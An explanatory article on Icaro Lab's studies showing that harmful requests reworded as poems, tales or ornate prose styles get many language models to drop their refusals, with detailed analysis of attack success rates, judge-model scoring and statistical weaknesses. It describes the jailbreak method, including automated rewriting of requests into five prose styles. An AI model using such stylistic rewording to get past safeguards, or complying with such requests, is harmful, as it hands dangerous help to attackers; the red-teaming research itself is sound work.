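# The Italian poetry tests of AI safety controls

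## What was reported in May 2026

On 14 May 2026 The New York Times published *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, by Cade Metz and Tiffany Hsu. They reported that researchers in Italy had used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems into ignoring their safety controls. The systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the controls are meant to keep them from helping people build weapons, spread disinformation or break into computer networks. The researchers belong to Icaro Lab in Rome, which published four studies between November 2025 and May 2026 of how models that refuse a harmful request in plain prose will often answer it when it is reworded in a literary style.

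Metz and Hsu gave poetry only a few sentences near the top of the article, with a single example about a hidden bomb, and then turned to how weak such controls are in general. For many systems, they wrote, guardrails (the usual word in the press for safety controls) are "more like suggestions than barriers". All the leading companies build them with the same basic techniques, and researchers have kept finding ways round them since the AI boom began in late 2022. When a company closes one loophole, another opens. Some stay open because closing them can also hinder legitimate users. The security firm LayerX found a loophole that let users attack computer networks with Claude, Anthropic's model, but a fix might also have hampered people who use Claude to defend a network.

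Metz and Hsu also reported that in 2025 researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 on attacks against six models. Their prompts for misinformation worked every time on chatbots from Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and more than 80 per cent of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models succeeded. The subject had become more pressing in the weeks before the article, because weak controls matter more when models are more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic had limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos, to a small number of organisations because it was so quick to find software vulnerabilities.

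The article quotes Piercosma Bisconti, one of the Italian researchers and a co-founder of the company DexAI. He said that poetry is only one of many cases, and that a user can get past the guardrails by rewording a prompt "in nearly any stylistic way". If he is right, training a model to be wary of verse would fix very little.

Matt Fredrikson, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time", and that determined people can bypass them, sometimes without much effort. He co-wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper that Icaro Lab's researchers cite. Both men have a business interest in the problem. Fredrikson runs Gray Swan AI, a start-up that helps companies secure their AI systems. DexAI develops methods for judging the social and ethical effects of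 AI and offers them to clients, according to *DEXAI*, a partner page from LUCIA, a research project that the company advises on ethics. These interests don't make their statements wrong, and the lab's papers describe enough of the method for others to check much of the work.

Other newspapers reprinted the article. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) includes both quotations, under a headline that emphasizes the poems. In Malaysia, The Star ran a shorter version, *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, which kept the claim about 31 systems but left out Bisconti's remark. Anyone who read only that version could easily conclude that verse itself got past the controls.

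### Where the number 31 comes from

Metz and Hsu did not name Icaro Lab or any study, but the number they gave matches only one of the lab's papers. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) reported a test of 31 models, more than any of the lab's other studies.

However, the match is imperfect, because the five rewriting styles that Galisai and colleagues list do not include verse, and the lab's study of poems, which came out five months earlier, covered 25 models. The reporters most likely combined the number from the later study with the poems from the earlier one. The researchers may instead have told them about unpublished trials of poems on newer models; the article does not include enough detail to tell. Among the published papers, "31 systems" matches one and "poetry" matches the other. The two papers used different models and different rewritten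 requests, so the figures from one do not apply to the other.

The word "trick" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model's safety controls failed once or nearly every time, and the 31 models differed widely in how often this happened.

### Icaro Lab and its four studies

Farrant's (2025) Euronews report, *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, described Icaro Lab as an initiative of DexAI. The lab works closely with Sapienza University of Rome, and most of its authors give both affiliations. One of them, Federico Pierucci, is also at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Bisconti earned his doctorate in the ethics of technology there and leads the project for a European standard on trustworthy AI, according to a profile on OpenWebSearch.eu. His standards role is relevant because the lab's papers also make claims about European rules.

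DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) named Bisconti, Pierucci and Matteo Prandi as the lead researchers on the poems. Their team draws on engineering, computer science, linguistics and philosophy, and is named after Icarus, who flew too close to the sun, as a warning against overconfidence. Pierucci told DW that researchers already knew that adding a mathematically generated string of text to the end of a request can disrupt a model. (Fredrikson's 2023 paper is about attacks of this kind.) He and his colleagues wondered whether ordinary language could do the same if it was surprising enough, and poetry was their first candidate.

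The four studies appeared over about six months:

- **November 2025, poems.** Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests in verse to 25 models from nine providers. The poems that the researchers wrote by hand drew unsafe answers 62 per cent of the time.
- **January 2026, stories.** Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, placed the requests inside short tales and tested 26 models, the same 25 and one more from Google.
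- **April 2026, the 31-model test.** Galisai and colleagues moved to a largely newer set of models and to several styles of rewriting.
- **May 2026, one model's internals.** Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, examined the inner workings of Qwen3-14B to find out why rewording succeeds. Qwen3-14B is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

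Six people co-wrote all four papers, so any agreement among the studies comes from one group using much the same method each time. Ca’ Foscari University of Venice also presents the first three studies as one line of research in *Adversarial Poetry*, its announcement of a symposium for October 2026. Farrant covered the poetry result on 1 December 2025 and DW did so two weeks later, both before The New York Times.

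### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns patterns from a vast amount of text, including encyclopedia articles, news stories and computer programs. At that stage it does not reliably refuse requests. Metz and Hsu note that a user can get such a model to explain how to buy illegal firearms online. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which the model learns from examples to decline harmful requests.

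Sorokoletova and colleagues name the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Constitutional training replaces much of that human feedback with judgements by an AI model that applies a written set of principles. In all of these methods, the model learns from prompts and responses that indicate in some way what the developer wants.

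After thousands of such examples, the model also declines many requests that were not in its training. This is the purpose of the training, because no developer could list every dangerous question in advance. But the model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden subjects, and developers can find out how far that tendency extends beyond the examples only by trying requests that look different from them.

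A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks assign the model a fictional role, some build up over a long conversation, and some depend on heavy computation. Icaro Lab's are simpler. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send only one text message, with no second try, and who doesn't know how the model was built and can't change its settings. Many people could carry out an attack that works under those limits, which is a large part of why the results drew attention.

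### How the lab counts a failure

To measure the effect of rewording, the researchers needed harmful requests in ordinary wording. For most of their work they used AILuminate, a public set of test requests from the industry body MLCommons. The version in the poetry study has 1,200 requests, spread evenly over 12 kinds of harm. These include violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons capable of mass killing, but also defamation, breach of copyright, and specialised advice on matters like health, law and personal finance. Half of the requests come from an imagined user with some skill and half from one without.

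Metz and Hsu used a bomb as their example, but the set is broad, and an "unsafe answer" in these studies may equally be libel or reckless financial advice.

A baseline prompt is a request in its original, direct wording. The researchers send it and the reworded version to a model separately, then compare the answers. In the poetry study, they sent 2,400 prompts to each of 25 models and got about 60,000 answers, far too many for a small team to read. They therefore used judge models, which are language models that label another model's answer as safe or unsafe. Three judge models labelled each answer independently, and the researchers used the majority label. A refusal counted as safe. An answer with instructions, technical details or substantial advice that would help someone do harm counted as unsafe. Human reviewers then checked a sample of the labels.

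From the labels comes the number that all four studies report, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (unsafe answers ÷ all answers) × 100

In the poetry study, the researchers sent their 20 curated poems, which they had written by hand, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini gave unsafe answers to all 20, a rate of 100 per cent. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 2, a rate of 10 per cent. The combined rate is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent, which is far from either model's own rate.

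The same caution applies to any average over 25 or 31 models, because it depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Some models also give unsafe answers to a share of the baseline prompts, so the effect of the rewording is the difference between the rates for reworded and baseline prompts. If a model gives unsafe answers to 8 per cent of the baseline prompts and 43 per cent of the reworded ones, the rewording accounts for 35 percentage points.

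## The test of 31 models

In the April 2026 study that matches the number in the news, Galisai and colleagues found that models gave unsafe answers to 3.84 per cent of baseline prompts and to about 55 per cent of the same requests after a language model had rewritten them. They call their test the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark.

Galisai and colleagues tested 31 models to measure stylistic robustness, which is a model's ability to refuse the same harmful request however someone words it. Leading models now refuse nearly all the blunt requests in public test sets, but the researchers suspect that this is partly because those requests resemble the examples in refusal training. They think that single messages can still be a serious threat and deserve attention alongside long, elaborate conversations.

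### How the test worked

The researchers took their requests from AILuminate and sorted them into 15 kinds of harm. These are the 12 kinds from the poetry study, with specialised advice split into advice on elections, finance, health and law. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, then rewrote the requests in five styles. Each rewritten request kept its harmful goal and its label for the kind of harm.

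Someone with no literary talent could repeat this automatic rewriting on new requests, whereas the 20 curated poems took some skill to write.

However, the rewriting changes the style of the request and also gives the model a piece of scholarly analysis to do. PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build*, a news report from the week the paper came out, also describes the prompts as more than harmful requests in flowery language. The success rates therefore measure both changes together and don't show how the models would have done if only the style had changed.

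The test assumes an attacker with the same limits as in the poetry study. The researchers sent the prompts through the companies' public programming interfaces, which let software exchange text with a model directly, and did not adapt them to any model. A real attacker could try again after a refusal and tailor the wording to one model, both of which the test rules out. Federico Pierucci, a co-author, told PC Gamer that a model that has complied once is often more willing to go on helping, an effect the test did not measure.

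Three judge models again labelled the answers, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The judges were GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, all open-weight models that were also among the 31 tested. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote the requests, answered them and helped label the answers. This did not obviously improve its result, since its attack success rate of 74.5 per cent is the sixth highest.

### Five prose styles and no verse

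The five styles are all prose. Galisai and colleagues name them Adversarial Tales (a science-fiction tale), Semiosphere (bureaucratic language), Hermeneutics (a text that calls for deep interpretation), Scholasticism (a theological debate) and Stream of Consciousness (a memoir). The science-fiction tale comes from the lab's January study.

In the paper's introduction, the researchers mention poetry, along with hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), as an example of the ideas that inspired the rewriting. They also present the test as an extension of their work on poems and tales. But they describe only the five prose styles in their method and give no result for verse.

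Other accounts of the lab's work fit this reading. PC Gamer spoke to two of the researchers and described a November study of poems followed by a broader test in other styles. Ca' Foscari University of Venice also lists the poetry work and the later "adversarial humanities" work as separate steps. The models differ too. Bisconti and colleagues tried their poems on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, among others, whereas the April list has Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

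The mismatch could also have come about because the reporters, Metz and Hsu, had the right study in mind but used "poetic" loosely, to mean ornate. The only sample prompt in their New York Times article, as reprinted by The Indian Express, is one line of heavy metaphor with no rhyme or line breaks. They present it as verse and metaphor, but it could as easily come from one of the prose styles, some of which are also full of metaphor. This too is a guess, since the number 31 is the only link between the article and this paper.

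The mix-up matters less for Bisconti's own claim that nearly any change of style will get past the guardrails, because a test of five prose styles supports that claim better than another test of poems would. But the test covers only five styles, all from one laboratory and all with an analytical task attached, and some worked better than others.

### Results by style and by kind of harm

The theological style was the most effective, drawing unsafe answers 64.7 per cent of the time. The stream-of-consciousness style was the least effective, at 36.8 per cent. If the researchers used each style equally often, the other three averaged about 58 per cent, so stream of consciousness did clearly worse than the rest. It still drew unsafe answers almost ten times as often as the baseline prompts did.

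PC Gamer put the increase at "10 to 20 times" in its headline. The rates by style give a slightly lower range, from 9.6 times for the memoir to 16.8 times for the theological debate. The multiple is so large mainly because the starting rate is so small, and that rate, 3.84 per cent, may be too low. Matteo Prandi, another author, told PC Gamer that the original prompts are very explicit and so easy to recognise, and that developers train and fine-tune their models on public data sets of this kind. If a model has in effect been trained on AILuminate's requests, its refusals show only that it has learned to refuse those requests.

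A better comparison would include a third group of prompts that are blunt but newly written, so that no developer could have trained on them. Models would probably answer more of these than of the AILuminate originals, which would shrink the gap. The gap would be very unlikely to close, because the rate at which models answer blunt requests would have to rise about fourteenfold.

The kind of harm made less difference than one might expect. The rewritten prompts succeeded most often with advice on elections (69.0 per cent), followed by non-violent crimes (66.2), defamation (62.4) and violent crimes (60.3). They succeeded least often with child sexual exploitation, where the rates for the individual models average a little over 40 per cent. Galisai and colleagues conclude that the weakness is general and not due to any single subject. That is a fair reading of the 31 models taken together,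 but it does not hold for every model.

### From 9 per cent to 81 per cent

The attack success rate for rewritten prompts ranged from 9.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The table gives the lowest and highest rates that Galisai and colleagues found among each company's models.

| Company | Models with results | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
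|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 25.5 |
| OpenAI | 4 | GPT-5.4 Mini: 22.5 | GPT-OSS 20B: 59.5 |
| MiniMax | 1 | MiniMax M2.7: 29.2 | MiniMax M2.7: 29.2 |
| Qwen | 5 | Qwen 3.5 27B: 29.3 | Qwen 3 Max Thinking: 63.8 |
| xAI | 2 | Grok 4.1 Fast: 54.2 | Grok 4.20: 77.2 |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Scout: 61.5 | Llama 4 Maverick: 63.6 |
| ByteDance | 3 | Seed 2.0 Lite: 62.5 | Seed 2.0 Mini: 72.0 |
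| Mistral AI | 2 | Mistral Small 2603: 65.2 | Mistral Large 2512: 79.8 |
| Google | 4 | Gemma 4 31B IT: 68.4 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview: 81.0 |
| Z.ai | 2 | GLM 5.1: 72.3 | GLM 5 Turbo: 75.3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | DeepSeek R1 0528: 72.6 | DeepSeek V3.2: 74.5 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | Kimi K2.5: 74.1 | Kimi K2.5: 74.1 |

All 31 systems gave some unsafe answers, so in that sense the researchers did trick them all. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to about one prompt in 11 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to about four in five, a nearly ninefold difference that the news article doesn't show.

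Few models gave unsafe answers at a rate close to the 55 per cent average. Ten models had rates of 41.1 per cent or lower, and the other 21 had rates of 54.2 per cent or higher. The median model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave unsafe answers 63.6 per cent of the time, and eleven models exceeded 70 per cent.

Anthropic had the lowest rate of any company, 16.7 per cent, followed by MiniMax with 29.2. OpenAI and Qwen were both at about 42 per cent. OpenAI's figure combines rates of 30.2 and 22.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which the company runs on its own servers, with rates of 55.6 and 59.5 per cent for its open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B.

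Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4, and Mistral's small model did better than its large one. But Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse than its two larger ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's most capable model in the test, gave unsafe answers 73.2 per cent of the time.

Good results on baseline prompts did not predict good results on rewritten ones. Rewriting raised the rate of unsafe answers least for Anthropic, by 14 percentage points, and most for Moonshot AI, by 72.5. Subtracting these increases from the rates after rewriting gives baseline rates of a little under 3 per cent for Anthropic's models and a little under 2 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On blunt requests alone, Kimi K2.5 would have looked slightly safer than Claude, but after rewriting, its rate of unsafe answers was more than four times Claude's.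 This is probably the paper's best evidence for its main argument, that tests with blunt requests are a poor guide to how a model treats less obvious ones.

The models also differed in which subjects they handled safely. On weapons capable of mass killing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them 8.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 90.7 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 90.5 per cent for Mistral Large 2512. The average for this subject, 57.5 per cent, is close to the average for all subjects, but some models did much better on weapons than they did overall and others did much worse. Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate of 33.3 per cent on weapons against 54.2 overall, and Llama 4 Scout had 80.0 against 61.5. Some developers seem to have taken special care to protect this subject, through refusal training or separate filters. The researchers saw only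 the models' answers, so they could not tell which.

The two Claude models were far more resistant than most on weapons, but their failure rate of zero comes from too small a sample to show that they never fail. Other models' percentages suggest that each model faced about 45 prompts on the subject. With no failures in 45 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

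Most of the unsafe answers from those two models concerned less deadly subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe answer rate of 34.8 per cent on financial advice, 31.0 on elections and 29.2 on intellectual property, but 2.2 on violent crimes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on financial advice (21.7), defamation (19.6) and legal advice (19.5), and also had a rate of 2.2 on violent crimes. A request about a hidden bomb, like the one in the news article, would count as either a weapon or a violent crime, and both models almost always refused requests on those subjects.

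Galisai and colleagues warn against reading the results only as a ranking of companies, because even the best companies' models became much less safe after the rewriting. Anthropic's failure rate rose to 16.7 per cent, about six times its rate on baseline prompts. But the differences between companies show that a high failure rate is avoidable, since all of the models faced the same kinds of rewritten prompts and some refused most of them.

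### Figures that do not agree

The paper contains several inconsistencies, most of them small. Galisai and colleagues give the overall attack success rate as 55.75 per cent in the abstract and 55.14 per cent in the results, so the gap between baseline and rewritten prompts is 51.9 points in one place and 51.3 in another. The average of the 31 models' rates, with every model counting equally, is 55.75 per cent. The lower number is probably the share of unsafe answers among all answers pooled together, which gives more weight to models with more answers. Several models with high rates seem to have answered fewer prompts than the Claude models did, which would lower the pooled figure. Both are legitimate averages, but the researchers do not explain that they used two.

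The list of models doesn't match the results. The list includes GPT-5.4 Nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which does. Both contain 31 names. Galisai and colleagues write that the models come from 11 providers, which is correct for the list, but the results cover 12 because they include MiniMax. OpenAI's average of about 42 per cent matches the average of its four models with results, so it evidently excludes GPT-5.4 Nano. The list also has Qwen3 Max where the results have Qwen 3 Max Thinking. These may be two names for one model or two different settings of it, and anyone repeating the test would need to know which.

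A more serious problem is the lack of a clear account of how many prompts each model answered. Galisai and colleagues say the benchmark has 7,047 items. AILuminate's 1,200 requests in five styles would make 6,000 prompts, and adding the originals would bring the total to 7,200, which leaves 153 unaccounted for. PC Gamer reported that the researchers had made 3,600 prompts public.

The percentages suggest that each model received far fewer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 7.1 per cent on elections matches 3 unsafe answers out of 42, and its 2.2 per cent on violent crimes matches 1 out of 45 or 46. Across all the models, the percentages are consistent with about 30 to 48 prompts for each of the 15 kinds of harm, or at most 720 prompts per model. Since 720 is a fifth of 3,600, each model may have received every request in only one of the five styles, but Galisai and colleagues don't describe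 such an arrangement.

With 500 to 700 answers per model, each model's overall rate is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Chance can't explain the gap between 9.2 and 81.0 per cent, or between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could easily explain the gap between Kimi K2.5 at 74.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 74.5. For a single kind of harm, with about 45 answers per model, the uncertainty is up to 15 points either way, so a difference like the one between Claude Opus 4.6's 34.8 per cent on financial advice and its 31.0 on elections isn't meaningful.

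The main result, that rewriting raised the rate by about 50 points, still holds whichever average one uses and whichever of the two disputed models one leaves out.

### Newer models and public prompts

Companies have since replaced several of the 31 models with newer versions. RISE, a University of Basel research service that tests how well models handle historical documents, lists results for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.5, all successors to Claude Opus 4.6, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a successor to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a generation after GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, the successors to DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, were available within weeks of the paper. Both appear in *Boiling the Frog*, a May 2026 study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

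That study used attacks that run over several messages, and five of its models were also in the April test of 31 models by Galisai and colleagues. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 40 per cent of the attacks, compared with 8.9 per cent in the April test, while GLM 5.1 failed in 50 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so these differences don't show that either model improved or got worse. But a model that rarely fails against single reworded messages may still fail often against an attack spread over several messages, and models may rank differently in the two tests.

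Repeating the April test on newer models would give results that are hard to interpret, because developers can now use its prompts in refusal training. Prandi told PC Gamer that the researchers had contacted the model providers about the weakness, received no response, and "decided to make them respond" by publishing the prompts. If a later model refuses them all, it may have become better at recognising harmful requests in any wording, or it may only have learned to refuse these particular prompts, which is the problem Prandi sees with AILuminate. A convincing repeat would need new prompts, and preferably new styles.

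The old results stay relevant for open-weight models because people can keep running copies they have already downloaded, even after a company withdraws the model from its own servers. These models include Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, which had attack success rates of 74.1, 74.5 and 55.6 per cent in this test.

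## The experiments with poems and stories

The poems come from the study that Bisconti and colleagues published in November 2025; the 31-model test contained no verse. The researchers first gave 25 models 20 poems of their own, and 62 per cent of the answers were unsafe. They then gave the same models 1,200 harmful requests in plain prose and again in machine-written verse, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8 per cent to 43 per cent. They have since revised the paper, but its latest version has the same tables of results as the second version.

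### The 20 curated poems

Each curated poem is a request for help with one of four systemic risks named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons capable of mass killing, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI systems. The collection is much narrower and grimmer than AILuminate. Some poems are in English and others in Italian, and the published tables do not separate the two.

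Each model received each poem once, and 310 of the 500 answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twelve models gave unsafe answers to at least three-quarters of the poems. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to two poems each, and GPT-5 mini to one.

The researchers' text does not always match their table. They write that some companies exceeded 90 per cent, but only DeepSeek's models averaged more than that (92 per cent), and Google's averaged 88. They put the Claude models at 45 to 55 per cent, but the table lists 45, 35 and 10. The table is more reliable, because its 25 rates average exactly 62 per cent, as do the rates they list separately for the 20 poems.

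The most successful poem drew unsafe answers from 84 per cent of the models and the least successful from 24 per cent. The six poems about cyberattacks averaged 78 per cent, the four about loss of control 68, the seven about weapons 53 and the three about manipulation 44. These groups are very small, and the three manipulation poems alone range from 24 to 60 per cent, so a different set of poems could easily change the ranking of the subjects.

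The researchers did not also send these 20 requests in plain prose, so nobody can tell how much of the 62 per cent is due to the verse.

### How much 20 answers can show

Twenty answers per model are too few to prove that GPT-5 nano, which gave no unsafe answers, is safe from poetry, or that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave only unsafe ones, has no defence against it.

Suppose that a model would give unsafe answers to a share *p* of an endless supply of similar poems. The chance that it answers 20 of them safely is

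(1 − *p*)²⁰

If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so more than a third of such models would finish with a perfect score. If *p* is 17 per cent, the chance falls to about 2.4 per cent. Statisticians usually rule out a rate when it would produce a result as extreme as the observed one less than 2.5 per cent of the time, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. By that rule, a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with any true rate up to about 17 per cent. The same calculation for other scores gives these ranges:

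| Model | Unsafe answers out of 20 | Observed rate (%) | Compatible true rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 to 17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 25 |
| GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 10 | 1 to 32 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10 | 50 | 27 to 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 100 | 83 to 100 |

The usual textbook approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with so few answers. For GPT-5 nano it gives a range of 0 to 0, as if the result were certain, and for GPT-5 a range of −3 to 23 per cent, although a rate cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in a real test of 20 questions. They recommend E. B. Wilson's 1927 interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact method behind the table a little too cautious. Wilson's method gives 0 to 16 per cent for GPT-5 nano and 3 to 30 per cent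 for GPT-5, so using it instead of the exact method would make little difference here.

The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano differ by two poems, which could be chance. If the two models were equally safe and gave two unsafe answers between them, both would come from the same model about half the time. The same problem arose in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a test of seven models, when one defence appeared to raise the number of successful attacks on a model from 10 out of 20 to 12. The researchers called the difference too small to support a strong claim. But the gap between GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro is far too large to be chance.

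The average over all models is more reliable than any single model's rate, but less reliable than 500 answers might suggest, because all 25 models answered the same 20 poems. The variation between poems implies an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way. This range accounts only for chance in the selection of poems, but the poems are not a random sample, because the researchers wrote and chose them.

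### The 1,200 generated poems

For the larger experiment, a language model, DeepSeek R1, turned AILuminate's 1,200 requests into English verse in the style of five of the curated poems, so the two sets of verse are related. The researchers discarded fewer than 1 per cent of the new poems, because the harmful request in them had shifted into another category. They sent each poem and each of the 1,200 baseline prompts once to every model, under its company's default safety settings.

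Models gave unsafe answers to 8.08 per cent of the baseline prompts and 43.07 per cent of the poems, a rise of 35 points. This is much better evidence about verse than the results for the curated poems, because each request appears as both a baseline prompt and a poem, and a rate from 1,200 answers is uncertain by at most three points. The table shows the results by company, with the average for the curated poems in the last column.

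| Company | Models | Baseline prompts (%) | Generated poems (%) | Rise (points) | Curated poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9 | 72.0 | 62.2 | 92 |
| Google | 3 | 8.9 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 88 |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.3 | 62.2 | 55.9 | 80 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9 | 70.7 | 48.8 | 87 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 75 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3 | 46.5 | 38.2 | 70 |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9 | 35.0 | 23.1 | 40 |
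| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 30 |

The curated poems drew unsafe answers more often than the generated ones from every company's models. The most likely reasons are that people wrote the curated poems with care and that the two sets ask for different things, but the study can't separate these effects. From curated to generated poems, the rate of unsafe answers falls proportionally most for the safest models. DeepSeek's average falls by about a fifth and Anthropic's by more than four-fifths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave unsafe answers to all 20 curated poems, gave safe answers to a third of the generated ones.

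The kind of harm again made only a moderate difference. Requests that violate someone's privacy had the highest rate in verse, 52.8 per cent, and the largest rise, 44.7 points. Requests for sexual content had the lowest rate, 36.5 per cent, and the smallest rise, 24.6 points, partly because models already answered more of them in prose. The ranking of subjects evidently does not carry over from one test to another. Specialised advice was in the lower half of the list here, at 40.4 per cent, but one kind of it, advice on elections, came first in the 31-model test.

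Bisconti and colleagues also compare their poems with the jailbreaks that MLCommons uses in its tests. Those jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 20.11 to 39.93 per cent, a smaller rise than the poems achieved, and the researchers infer that verse moves a request further from what models learned to refuse than specialised techniques do. The comparison can't support that inference, because MLCommons uses its own system to label answers, and the researchers themselves warn against assuming that the two systems apply the same criteria. The baseline rates, before any request was reworded, also differed widely, at 20 per cent in the MLCommons test and 8 per cent in the researchers' test.

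The researchers' own table contradicts their claim that average rates on the curated poems show no systematic advantage for proprietary models, which run only on a company's own servers. The 12 open-weight models average 76 per cent and the 13 proprietary ones 49. The generated poems show a similar gap, 54 per cent against 33. The advantage comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those two companies, the averages on the curated poems are 80 per cent for open-weight models and 76 for proprietary ones, so the researchers' broader point, that the company matters more than whether a model is open, still holds.

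### "Universal" and "18 times"

The title of the poetry study calls verse a "universal" jailbreak, and the researchers write that it gets past safety mechanisms "across all evaluated models". On the ordinary meaning of the words this is false. GPT-5 nano answered all 20 curated poems safely. On the generated poems, seven of the 25 models had rates below 10 per cent:

- Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.6
- GPT-5 nano: 1.5
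- GPT-5 mini: 3.7
- Claude Opus 4.1: 5.5
- GPT-5: 6.1
- GPT-OSS 120B: 8.9
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 9.7

The next model, GPT-OSS 20B, is well above them at 23.3 per cent.

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.27 per cent on prose (about 27 answers) to 0.60 per cent on verse (about 7), a drop that chance would rarely produce. GPT-5 nano's rate rose from 0.82 per cent (about 10 answers) to 1.47 per cent (about 18), which could well be chance. For the other 23 models, the rise is too large for chance to explain well, though for GPT-5 mini it was under two percentage points.

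Bisconti and colleagues use "universal" in a weaker sense. In the story study, they call an attack universal if it has more than trivial success against every family of models they tested without being adjusted for a particular model. The curated poems meet that standard, since even OpenAI's models failed on 26 per cent of them. The generated poems meet it for at most eight of the nine companies. Whether a rise from 2.1 to 5.2 per cent for Anthropic is trivial depends on how the models are used. It would matter in a service with millions of users, but it would be of little help to an attacker with one attempt.

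"Widespread" would have been a fair word. Seven of the nine companies had rises of more than 20 points.

The abstract also gives rates "up to 18 times higher" for verse than for prose. That multiple comes from a single model, Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.93 to 55.44 per cent (closer to 19 times). The multiple is so high because the model's rate for prose was so low. Nine other models had larger rises in percentage points. DeepSeek's V3.1 chat model had the largest, 67.9 points, but its multiple was less than nine. GPT-OSS 120B had the second-highest multiple, about 11, although it answered more than nine in ten poems safely. Across all the models, the rate for verse was 5.3 times the rate for prose. The introduction, however, gives an increase of up to three times for all the companies, which is too low for seven of the nine.

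### The 40 stories

In January 2026 Bisconti and colleagues published results for 40 short tales they had also written by hand. The 26 models tested gave unsafe answers 71.3 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 33 per cent, and Qwen3 Max and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the highest, 94 per cent. Twenty models had rates above 50 per cent.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly withstood the generated poems but not the stories. The seven models that gave unsafe answers to less than 10 per cent of the generated poems averaged 5 per cent on those poems and about 44 per cent on the stories. GPT-5 nano's rate rose from 0 per cent on the curated poems to 38 per cent on the stories, and GPT-5's rose from 10 to 43 per cent. Of the lab's early results, this one has the best claim to the word "universal", because every model gave unsafe answers to about a third or more of the stories.

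The paper is careless with its numbers, though, and one of the problems could affect the main result. According to their captions, the three tables that break the results down by subject, company and model size cover only the ten best-performing tales, while the table of individual models covers all 40. Yet the overall rate is about 71 per cent in all four, and ten tales picked for their success should score higher than the full set. The company averages calculated from the table of models also closely match those in the table of companies, so the tables almost certainly describe the same answers, and some of the captions must be wrong. If the three captions about ten tales are wrong, the main result is unaffected. If the other one is wrong, 71.3 per cent is the rate for ten tales that the researchers selected because they worked, and the rate for all 40 would be lower.

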